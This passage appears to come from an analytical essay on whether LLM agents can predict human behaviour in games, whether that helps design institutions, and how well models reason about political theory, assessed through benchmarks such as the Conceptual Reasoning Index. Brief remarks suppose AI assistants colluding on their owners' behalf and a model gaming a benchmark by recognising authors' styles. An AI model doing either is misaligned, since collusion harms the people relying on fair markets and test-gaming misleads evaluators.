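Manning and Horton began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. A player who ignores the other asks for 20, one who expects 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The theory of level-k reasoning describes people by how many of these steps they take. The seed data came from 108 students, about three quarters of whom had asked for 17, 18 or 19.

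Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts. The researchers then wrote ten instructions, most of which described different depths of reasoning, and calculated which mix best matched the students. That mix was 47% agents whose reasoning varied between one and three steps, 34% whose reasoning varied between none and five, 11% that picked low numbers at random, and a few others. It reduced the KL divergence between the model's choices and the students' from 2.7 to 0.3.

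The researchers then tested the mix on two variants of the game with different payoffs, which they had not used to choose it. The divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in one and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. Instructions without a relevant theory failed this test. A mix of agents that each always picked one fixed number matched the original data perfectly but did worse than the plain model on both variants. Agents told to act like historical figures, mostly Julius Caesar, did not fit the original data well. In four further games with 955 new participants, the theory-based agents' error was 53% to 73% lower than the plain model's.

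For the largest test, the researchers created 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the guaranteed payment, and the size of the bonus and the conditions for winning it. Some games rewarded cooperation and others competition. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and published their plan before collecting human data. The final analysis covered 4,249 people, who each made one choice in one of 1,490 games. The researchers had built the agents months earlier and didn't adjust them.

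To compare the agents with a rival prediction, the researchers calculated

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{j}\ln\frac{P_{\text{agents}}(y_{sj})}{P_{\text{rival}}(y_{sj})}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of games, $m_s$ the number of people who played game $s$, and $y_{sj}$ the choice of person $j$. A value of 1.5 means that the agents typically gave people's actual choices one and a half times the probability that the rival did. One rival was Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Another was the cognitive hierarchy model, a theory in which some people choose at random and others respond to those who think less far ahead.

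| Rival prediction | Agents compared with the rival | Rival compared with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 | 1.00 |

The last column follows from the one before it (for example, $1.22/1.38 \approx 0.88$), and it makes the result less impressive. Treating every option as equally likely predicted people's choices better than equilibrium theory, the cognitive hierarchy model or plain GPT-4o did. All three tended to concentrate probability on a few options, and this measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The agents beat equal probabilities by a modest margin. In a game with ten options, equal probabilities give each one 10%, and a ratio of 1.22 corresponds to about 12% for the option a person chose.

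In the comparison, the researchers assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time. Without this assumption, an equilibrium prediction would score infinitely badly whenever someone departed from it. The agents still scored better when the rate was 5%, 10% or 30%. Many of the games have several equilibria, and one has more than 10,000, so equilibrium theory's score depends partly on the method for picking an equilibrium. The cognitive hierarchy model used a standard setting from earlier experiments because there were no data from the new games to adjust it. That comparison was not in the published plan.

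Still, the agents made useful predictions about games with no earlier data. The option they predicted as most likely was the one people chose 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The agents used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

### From games to constitutions

Manning and Horton drew their games at random from a population of 883,320 games, so the average result should hold across that population. They claim no guarantee beyond it. Researchers have no similar population of constitutions from which they could draw 1,500 at random and assign people to live under them. Countries have adopted only a few hundred constitutions, for reasons connected to their histories, and each has operated alongside courts, parties and habits that a copy elsewhere would lack.

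People in institutions also behave differently from the participants, who made a single choice, without talking to anyone, under rules they couldn't change. The participants earned 50 cents for taking part, plus a 1% chance of a larger bonus. Under a new voting rule, parties would recruit different candidates, campaigns would advise supporters how to rank them, and the losers might try to repeal the rule. An agency's staff learn which targets their managers check, and the businesses it regulates learn which inspectors are lenient. These responses develop over years and involve groups, so they resemble the traders' agreement more than an isolated bid.

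The games give more support to predictions about how people will first respond to a rule than to predictions about how they will adapt to it. Agents of this kind might help a city predict whether voters will misunderstand a ranked ballot, or which of two tax forms people are more likely to fill in correctly. They could also help a designer discard proposals that fail even with simulated people. But a rule that works in simulation could still fail once real people have had time to organise around it.

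### When people respond to the rules

The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. A statistical pattern observed under one policy reflects people's decisions under that policy, so it may disappear when the policy changes. Suppose a small party wins 5% of the vote under plurality rule. Far more than 5% of voters might rank it first under instant runoff, because some supporters had been voting for a larger party to avoid wasting their votes, and an analyst can't tell how many from the old results.

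Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated taxpayers adapt to each new tax. This is an advance on extrapolating from old data, and the simulated taxpayers learned to lower their tax bills by gaming the tax rules. But they could adapt only through the actions the programmers had included, while real taxpayers can also move abroad or campaign against the tax. The simulated taxpayers' goals were also fixed, whereas real people may become less willing to pay if they consider a tax unfair.

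Manning and Horton suggest that language-model agents are less exposed to the critique, if at all, because they can read a new rule and reason about it. Their data support this only in part. One of their new games had the same strategic structure as the original but used the numbers 1 to 10. According to the researchers, the same mix of reasoners should have played both games identically. But the most common choice among the students who played the original was equivalent to 7, while the new participants most often chose 8. The depth of people's reasoning, or their beliefs about one another, apparently changed with the setting. The agents still predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices did, so they captured part of the change. A designer would need to know whether they could also do this after a major reform, which would give people much stronger reasons to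 reconsider their choices.

### Knowledge that designers lack

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners cannot have the knowledge they need, because it is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which supplier is unreliable, and a machinist knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is soon out of date, and people may be unable to put it into words. Hayek thought market prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it.

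AI can collect far more information than the planners of Hayek's day could, because language models can read millions of complaints, contracts and inspection reports. This weakens the part of Hayek's argument about volume, but some knowledge comes into existence only when people have to make a choice, and some people have reasons to hide what they know. The second-price auction handles these problems better than a larger database would, because the city doesn't have to learn the traders' values in advance. On Hayek's reasoning, AI could help most by designing more rules of this kind, though the theorem about voting limits how far that approach can go.

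James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) adds that planners often reshape society to fit their simplified picture of it. In Scott's best-known example, German forestry officials who wanted predictable timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first planting did well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up, but later plantings declined. The officials had measured timber and ignored the undergrowth, insects and fungi that the forest depended on. An AI planner has the same weakness if its simulation leaves out something important. A more powerful search may make the damage worse by finding designs that sacrifice what the simulation leaves out.

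People affected by a rule can sometimes point out what it leaves out. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was expected to add. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and whether it recognised differences in urgency. Everyone affected could then give their views in public consultations. The final formula weighs ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. A system like the Habermas Machine might shorten such a consultation by drafting and revising proposals in minutes, provided the people with the relevant knowledge take part.

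### Small reforms and political assistants

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper responded to the limits of planning by proposing piecemeal reform. Governments should make limited changes, compare the results with what they expected, and correct their mistakes before going further. A designer who follows this advice doesn't need to predict everything. DeepMind's researchers did something similar on a tiny scale in their redistribution experiments, testing each rule on new players and using the results to improve the next one.

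AI could make Popper's method more productive by proposing many small reforms and noticing early signs of failure. But the method needs changes that are small and reversible, and some institutions don't allow them. A city can't use two voting rules to elect the same mayor, and the politicians who win under a new rule have a reason to keep it. A partial reform can also fail where a complete one would have succeeded, for instance if a new agency receives duties but no power to enforce them. Even when small reforms are possible, trials and forecasts take time to check.

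Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, is more interested in helping people use and improve the institutions they have. Hall's essay *Building Political Superintelligence* presents AI as a way to reinvent self-government. In *Import AI 451*, Clark summarises "political superintelligence" as tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs and act more effectively. Governments could use AI to identify problems and hear from citizens. Each citizen could have an automated delegate that monitors politicians and suggests how to vote. These delegates might even serve as policymakers alongside human supervisors.

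This proposal fits Hayek's argument better than an AI planner, because decisions stay with the people who have the local knowledge. It also makes Lucas' problem harder. If every citizen and company has a capable assistant, people will find loopholes sooner, and past behaviour will be a worse guide to how they respond to a rule. In the licence auction, the traders' assistants might work out how to collude without the traders talking to each other. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists collusion between learning programs among the field's topics.

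Hall recognises several dangers. Campaigns could try to manipulate the delegates, and a delegate's advice might conflict with the interests of the company that runs it. Even if delegates represented voters faithfully, a few private companies would own the systems that citizens relied on, so Hall wants public rules for how those companies govern their models. Delegates might also share errors, and an election can't average out a mistake that most voters' delegates make.

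## How well do models argue about political theory and other contested questions?

A designer can prove what a voting rule leads to, or predict how people will respond to it, without knowing whether a city should want that result, which is a question for political theory. Theorists clarify concepts such as fairness and representation, test general principles against particular cases, and weigh conflicting values. Experiments and proofs can't settle most questions in political theory, so researchers test AI on parts of the work. They check whether a model can recognise a good objection, keep its beliefs consistent, find a counterexample or apply a philosopher's theory to a new case.

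### Why the disagreements last

Suppose a theorist holds that a candidate who would beat every rival head to head should become mayor. In the earlier example of a hundred voters, B wins under this principle, which seems fair. Now suppose 49 voters rank the candidates L, M, R, another 49 rank them R, M, L, and the other two rank M first. M beats each rival by 51 to 49 but is the first choice of only two people. If the theorist is reluctant to accept M as mayor, they can amend the principle, perhaps by requiring a minimum number of first choices, or they can keep it and decide that their reluctance was only a prejudice against compromise candidates.

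John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used the term reflective equilibrium for the point where a person's principles and considered judgements fit together after revisions of this kind. The method gives people a way to improve their views, but it doesn't tell them whether to revise the principle or the judgement when the two conflict. Two careful people who start with different judgements can reach different equilibria, and Rawls left open whether everyone would eventually agree. Critics such as Peter Singer object that a coherent set of beliefs may still rest on prejudice.

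The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave another reason for lasting disagreement in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Democracy, for example, can mean that citizens can remove their government, that everyone has an equal chance of holding office, or that people take an active part in politics. Most people value all three but rank them differently. Because calling a country democratic also praises it, nobody wants to give up the word to the other side. Gallie thought such disputes could continue indefinitely without anyone being confused, and that good arguments could still change people's minds.

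If Gallie is right, a tester can't grade a model's definition of democracy against an answer key but can still grade the model's arguments. It would also be a mistake for the model to present one definition as settled.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

People who disagree about a theory often agree about which objections to it are good. One objection to utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total welfare, is that it has trouble comparing infinite amounts of welfare. Without settling whether utilitarianism is true, both sides can see that this is a reasonable point against someone who defends the theory without restrictions, but almost irrelevant against someone who defends it only for finite cases.

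*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in the largest of the three tests it combines into a single score. Most of the researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the others work at Anthropic.

| Test | What the model does | What the score measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates 1,461 objections to 560 short texts | Agreement with expert ratings | 60% | 85 |
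| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences on contested questions | Logical consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers | 20% | About 100 |

A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. The ceiling for LMCA is about 85 because the experts don't fully agree, so the ceiling for the whole index is about $0.6\times 85+0.2\times 100+0.2\times 100=91$. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56.

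Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. The published scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current model may well score higher. But general ability doesn't perfectly predict performance on this index, since Claude Fable 5 was ahead of Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 here.

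### What the experts rate

For LMCA, experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how much it damages that target, and whether its claims are correct. They also give an overall rating. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A bad objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports a belief and could be true even if nobody had any moral duties. A good objection is that the second premise isn't purely factual,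 because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. Three experts rated the bad objection between 0 and 0.05 and the good one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9. In their 2025 paper on an earlier version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical mistake, in which the model reached its conclusion without much thought.

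Another text, closer to political theory, defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. One of its arguments is that voters can express their preferences honestly without thinking about strategy. The objection is that a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C does best to approve only A if C has no chance of winning, so the voter does have to think about strategy. Four experts considered the objection almost entirely correct but rated it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, presumably because the text also gives other reasons for approval voting. They disagreed more about how much it weakened the argument it targeted, with ratings from 0.55 to 0.94, so experts can apparently agree on how good an objection is without agreeing on exactly why.

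In the 2025 tests, letting a model reason at length before it rated an objection made little difference. The researchers measured how often a model put two objections in the wrong order, giving more weight to worse mistakes. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, while GPT-5, the best model, had an error of 0.080. Extra reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers suspected that reasoning skills from mathematics and code had not carried over to this task. Newer models have since done much better.

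### How far to trust the ratings

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The dataset contains 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 objections have only one rating, almost always Cooper's. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with Cooper when Cooper was wrong.

The researchers checked for this by having four to six people independently rate about 50 objections and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. On objections with more than one rating, people agreed with one another much more than they agreed with models. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. But the raters are a small group with overlapping interests in AI safety and decision theory, and they may share assumptions that a Marxist or a conservative political theorist would reject. Having theorists from several traditions rate the same objections would show how much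 any shared assumptions affect the ratings.

For the 2025 version, Cooper also reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This would have caught oversights, but not mistakes that Cooper and the models shared, so it may have made the models look better. A model could also gain points by recognising from an objection's style who had written it, because long objections written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by models were more often weak.

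A high score also wouldn't show that a model can produce political theory. The index measures how well models rate other people's objections to short texts. Cooper and colleagues also have a test of how well a model writes new objections, which another model rates after seeing expert ratings of earlier ones, but the index doesn't yet include it. Political theory also involves more than raising objections. *A Theory of Justice* became famous mainly because it offered a new way to think about justice, and none of the three tests measures whether a model can do that.

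### Consistent beliefs and settled questions

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers fit together. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to A, the claim that large inheritances are unjust. Another copy of the same model gives 55% to "A and B", where B is the claim that the state should tax such inheritances heavily. Both answers can't be right, because whenever "A and B" is true, A is true as well. The probability of A consists of two parts:

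$$P(A)=P(A \text{ and } B)+P(A \text{ and not } B)$$

With these answers, the second part would have to be $0.40-0.55=-0.15$, and a probability can't be negative. Consistent answers must therefore satisfy $P(A)\ge P(A \text{ and } B)$. A tester can find the mistake without knowing anything about the justice of inheritance.

The full dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by models, but only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves count towards the index. Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on the topic, but passing it is weak evidence that the model is right, because someone who is certain of every part of a false doctrine can be perfectly consistent. More capable models don't always do better on these tests. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that smaller models more often followed logic by giving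 a broad claim a higher probability than a specific claim that implies it. It warns against concluding that larger models are worse at reasoning overall.

DTBench is about choices whose outcome depends on someone predicting or copying the chooser. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example in which two exact copies of each other play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither player can affect the other's choice. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a copy will almost certainly make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but they agree on what each one recommends.

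According to Epoch AI, the DTBench score excludes 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as which choice it favours. The score is based on 407 other questions, which have objectively correct answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of these right, compared with 40% for random guessing. Models therefore come closest to a perfect score on DTBench, the test with an answer key. Even the highest-scoring models are still well below that on LMCA and ACCoRD.

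### Finding and repairing definitions

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a friend who lends someone a weapon, goes mad and then wants it back. Philosophers still propose definitions, look for counterexamples and repair the definitions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether models can do the same.

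Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each of 20 concepts, including friend, game, lie and consent. One copy of a model then wrote a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went through 1,200 rounds, and a mixture of three older or weaker models went through 6,000.

Five people with philosophical training (the two researchers and three graduate students) judged 60 of Opus 4.5's counterexamples. They accepted an average of 32%, while Opus 4.5 itself accepted 60%. The model still agreed somewhat with the people about which ones were good. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.42 against the majority of the human judges, while pairs of human judges scored between 0.10 and 0.38. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the model accepted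 a counterexample that the person rejected.

Everyone, including the model, agreed that a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing is a counterexample to defining a game as an activity done for fun. A later definition required rules, and the counterexample was children's make-believe, which has no fixed rules. Four of the five people denied that make-believe was a game. The model accepted the counterexample, partly because developmental psychologists and game theorists supposedly call make-believe a game.

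Repeating the process made the definitions longer but not better. Over 50 rounds with the mixed models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models often responded to counterexamples by adding lists of exceptions. If the share had fallen because better definitions had fewer flaws to find, the accuracy ratings should have kept rising. Showing the models all the previous rounds didn't help.

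The same model judged accuracy throughout, so it may have missed real improvements or reported false ones. Nobody asked philosophers to play 50 rounds under the same conditions, and they might have run out of ideas too. Some concepts may have no precise definition, as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued about games. For contested concepts such as democracy, a growing list of exceptions could therefore be a sign either that the task is impossible or that the model is doing it badly.

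In practice, the model judge's leniency could lead an AI system to change a theory unnecessarily. For example, political theorists since John Locke have argued about whether people who merely live in a country have consented to its laws. If the system revises a definition of consent to answer an invalid counterexample, that change affects every later step of the argument.

### Rawls and Nozick among the triangles

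Applying an existing theory to a new case is a more limited task and easier to mark. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały invented a world of intelligent geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and shapes can't choose how many angles they have. The researchers asked seven models, mostly leading open ones from December 2024, what would make this world just according to each of two philosophers, Rawls and Robert Nozick.

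Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only where these most benefit the worst off. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just, however unequal, if people acquired and exchanged what they have without violating anyone's rights.

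| Task | Rawls: models that succeeded | Nozick: models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the theory | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7, and 1 partly |
| Applying it to the shapes | 5 of 7, and 1 partly | 4 of 7 |
| Reflecting on the answer | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Models had more trouble with Nozick, who is cited less often, and Qwen2.5-7B mixed up the two theories. Only QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, reflected on its answers. The models weren't prompted to reflect, so the others may have been able to do it.

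Asghari and Biały graded the answers themselves, as they would grade students' essays, and they may have been generous. They marked Llama 3.1-8B as having applied Rawls' theory even though it misread which shapes were at a disadvantage. QwQ-32B, which impressed them most, suggested that few-angled shapes could dominate the council if their decisions improved life for the many-angled ones. This is a clever use of Rawls' principle about the worst off, but he gave priority to fair equality of opportunity, so a Rawlsian would first ask whether the number of angles matters to being a good councillor. If it doesn't, the arrangement is unjust even if it benefits everyone.

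Its answer on Nozick had a similar gap. The conclusion was that the system would be just if, among other conditions, the shapes had acquired their angles justly. But the shapes don't acquire their angles, and Nozick held that people are entitled to their natural gifts without having to deserve them. In both cases, a fluent and partly original answer missed the part of the theory most relevant to the question. Current models would probably do better. But even a perfect answer would show only that a model can work out what Rawls or Nozick would think, and theorists face the harder question of which of them to believe.

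### Rebuilding famous arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the premises and conclusion of an argument, a skill that students of political theory learn early. The arguments came from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In some questions the model received the premises and had to supply the conclusion, and in others it did the reverse.

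One argument uses Nozick's experience machine, which would give people as much pleasure as possible but cut them off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing it would be irrational. But refusing isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing with intrinsic value.

An AI judge compared the model's list of claims with the correct list and calculated

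$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's claims that are correct and $R$ is the share of the correct claims that the model found. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which sounds poor. But the score depends heavily on how many claims a model lists. A model that offers four possible conclusions, one of them right, has $P=0.25$ and $R=1$, and scores only 0.4. A model could also score 0 for splitting a correct conclusion into two correct halves.

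Much of the models' apparent weakness on those questions came from the format of the test. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that worked best for each. Choosing the best instructions after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement, but even with the same instructions for all five models, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

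Another experiment suggests the test may not measure reading or reasoning very well. When the researchers removed the source passage and left only the premises, most scores barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. The models already knew these arguments, so we learn little from these results about whether they can reconstruct an argument that nobody has summarised before, as political theorists often have to. Kierans and colleagues also have no human scores for comparison, and a single AI model extracted all the "correct" arguments, although a human reviewer rejected about a third of them.

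### Does it matter who wrote an argument?

Philosophers already have to decide what to do with arguments written by AI. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that peer-reviewed journals have published some AI-written articles and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Many people believe that readers should judge an argument on its merits, whoever or whatever produced it. If an AI system worked out how brains produce consciousness, it would be foolish to ignore the solution because of its source.

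The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever writes it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* argues that readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need evidence about which texts deserve attention. Expert authorship provides this evidence, he argues, because experts think better than language models and choose their words with a sensitivity they may not notice themselves. An expert who only reads and approves a model's draft doesn't exercise the same judgement, since it is easy to let an approximate word pass. Schwitzgebel doesn't oppose every use of AI in philosophy.

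The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to check the work. If Lean has verified a proof and experts have confirmed that the formal statement expresses the right theorem, nobody needs to know who wrote the proof. An article on justice may take a specialist several hours to assess, and the specialist could still be wrong.

Dale Miller replied that once a leading journal has published an article, it hardly matters who wrote it, because publication there is already strong evidence of quality. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the articles experts submit are good but only 5% of AI-written ones are, and that referees accept 80% of good articles and 10% of bad ones. Then 89% of the experts' published articles would be good, compared with 30% of the AI-written ones. If referees accepted only 1% of bad articles, the figures would be 99% and 81%. Authorship therefore matters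 less when peer review is strict, and it wouldn't matter at all if AI systems submitted good articles as often as experts did. So Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on how AI work compares with human work, which could change quickly.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky accepts that human word choice is valuable evidence but says journals have no public way to verify it. Editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own suspicions, which would favour authors they already trust and undermine anonymous review. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, shared a test that asks people to tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones, and reported that colleagues scored between 53% and 66%. Longer and more original writing should be easier to identify.

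Patrick Lin also defends ignoring AI-assisted contributions to online discussions because people who use AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Inspecting Intelligence describes Wei Dai's related worry that AI could derail progress in philosophy if it is persuasive but weak at the subject. Readers don't have time to judge every argument on its merits, so they need some way to choose which ones to consider. Whether a human or an AI wrote an argument is a fairer guide than the author's fame or employer only as long as it predicts quality better.

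Philosophers' opinions of AI may not be a reliable measure of its quality. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars, who assessed anonymised philosophical answers and gave interviews. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they became stricter about what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. They may have raised the standard to protect their profession, or they may have learned where the models were weak. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant share of philosophical research, which would make the field depend more on money for computing.

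Two competitions will provide some evidence. One is a one-time prize that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer in 2027 for essays in the philosophy of mind, which entrants may write with help from AI. They must remove anything that would reveal whether they used it, so the judges will have to assess the essays on their merits (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*).

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore are running a competition for essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI. Its aim is to "gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Autonomous AI agents could enter if a human custodian supplied a name and email address. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves.

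Each entrant could submit up to three essays and had to explain how they produced them. Those explanations may be as informative as the essays, because a person who picks the best of a hundred drafts has done much of the judging that is difficult for models. Ranking AI essays against one another won't show how the best compare with human work unless the judges also read unsigned essays by philosophers.

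## Does success on checkable questions justify trust on uncheckable ones?

Judges can say which of two essays on justice argues better, but nobody can look up which conclusion is right. Someone deciding how far to trust an AI system's conclusion about justice could look at the system's record on questions with known answers. People often judge human advisers this way. For example, a council may give more weight to an economist's views on fairness because the economist's forecasts have usually been right. That is reasonable only if the habits that produce good forecasts also produce good judgements about fairness.

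### Choosing a method by its record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a systematic version of this idea. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, describes it in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or to a theory's simplicity versus its fit with every detail of the data. Researchers would compare the systems' accuracy in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to the most accurate ones and trust their answers.

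Shulman's own account, in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, focuses on rules of reasoning. Examples include writing down a hypothesis before seeing the data and asking whether an argument would still seem good if the political parties in it changed places. Researchers would measure which rules make AI systems more accurate where the answers are knowable, then have the systems follow those rules on harder topics. Shulman expects this to work better than the way people handle such topics now, though the systems could do better than people and still be wrong.

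At least one such rule, Registered Reports, already has a track record. Under it, a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Shulman says perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas Registered Reports replicate about as well as one would expect from their published results.

Shulman also wants the set of rules to be short and simple, because a long enough list could contain the answer to every test question. A system that followed such a list would get perfect scores on the test but be useless on new questions.

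### What evolution shows

The main reason to think that training AI on checkable questions could help it reason well about uncheckable ones is that something similar happened in humans. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and being right about abstract puzzles helped with neither, yet it produced minds that can do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people know some things they can't verify, such as that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the observable universe. Developers might do better than evolution because they can aim at good reasoning directly.

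The example of the stars applies to only some claims in social science. We believe a star still exists after it passes out of sight because well-tested physics gives no reason for it to vanish. Similarly, evidence from cities that changed their voting rule can support a claim about what would have happened if another city had changed its rule. But no tested theory supports the claim that one voting rule treats people more justly than another. Developers also can't train directly for good reasoning about justice unless they can score it, and a rubric or a reward model is only a proxy.

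Philosophers have the same evolved minds and still give incompatible answers to many questions. If those questions have right answers, many philosophers must be wrong. So although evolution is good evidence that a mind shaped for other purposes can reach some abstract truths, it gives little reason to expect that such a mind will do so reliably. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that careful reasoning might only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, so that anyone who starts from bad assumptions stays wrong. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% or so chance that people could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

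### Why more of the same success stops helping

A method of forming beliefs could be sound everywhere, unsound, or sound only on the kinds of question where people can check its answers. The last of these is realistic. Everyday intuition suggests that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, so a method that ignores intuition may do very well in physics. But the same method would discard the considered judgements about particular cases that political theorists treat as evidence.

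Let the probabilities of the three possibilities be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 before any testing. A method of either of the first two kinds has a 90% chance of passing a set of checks, and an unsound one has a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a method which passes is sound everywhere is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.3\times0.9+0.4\times0.05}=\frac{0.27}{0.56}\approx0.48$$

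| The method is | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound everywhere | 0.300 | 0.482 | 0.499 |
| Sound only where checked | 0.300 | 0.482 | 0.499 |
| Unsound | 0.400 | 0.036 | 0.002 |

The first pass is valuable because it nearly rules out an unsound method. After that there is little left to gain. A thousand more passes of the same kind can't lift the first probability above 0.5, because the first two kinds of method pass equally often and the checks never favour one over the other. The ceiling is

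$$\frac{P(\text{sound everywhere})}{P(\text{sound everywhere})+P(\text{sound only where checked})}$$

with both probabilities taken from before the testing. Someone who started with 0.3 and 0.1 could become 75% confident, while someone who started with 0.1 and 0.5 could never get past 17%. Both could watch the same system prove every open conjecture in mathematics and still disagree this much about whether to trust it on justice.

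Much of the debate about Shulman's plan is therefore about how high to set the starting ratio. The evolutionary argument is a reason to set it high. So is Shulman's preference for short lists of simple rules, since a rule such as "consider the case with the parties reversed" is harder to secretly tailor to the test questions.

Training many systems and picking the best doesn't remove the ceiling. If several pass every check but disagree about inheritance tax, their scores give no reason to prefer one to another. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the best systems' views and trusting them most where they agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they made independent mistakes, but they would all have passed the same selection, and today's models already share many errors.

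### Tests that could tell the two apart

To get past the ceiling, researchers need questions whose answers they can grade, and on which a method that is sound everywhere does better than one that is sound only in easily checked fields. Partly checkable questions, where evidence can count for or against an answer without settling it, come closest to meeting both requirements. The expert-rated objections in the Conceptual Reasoning Index are an early example.

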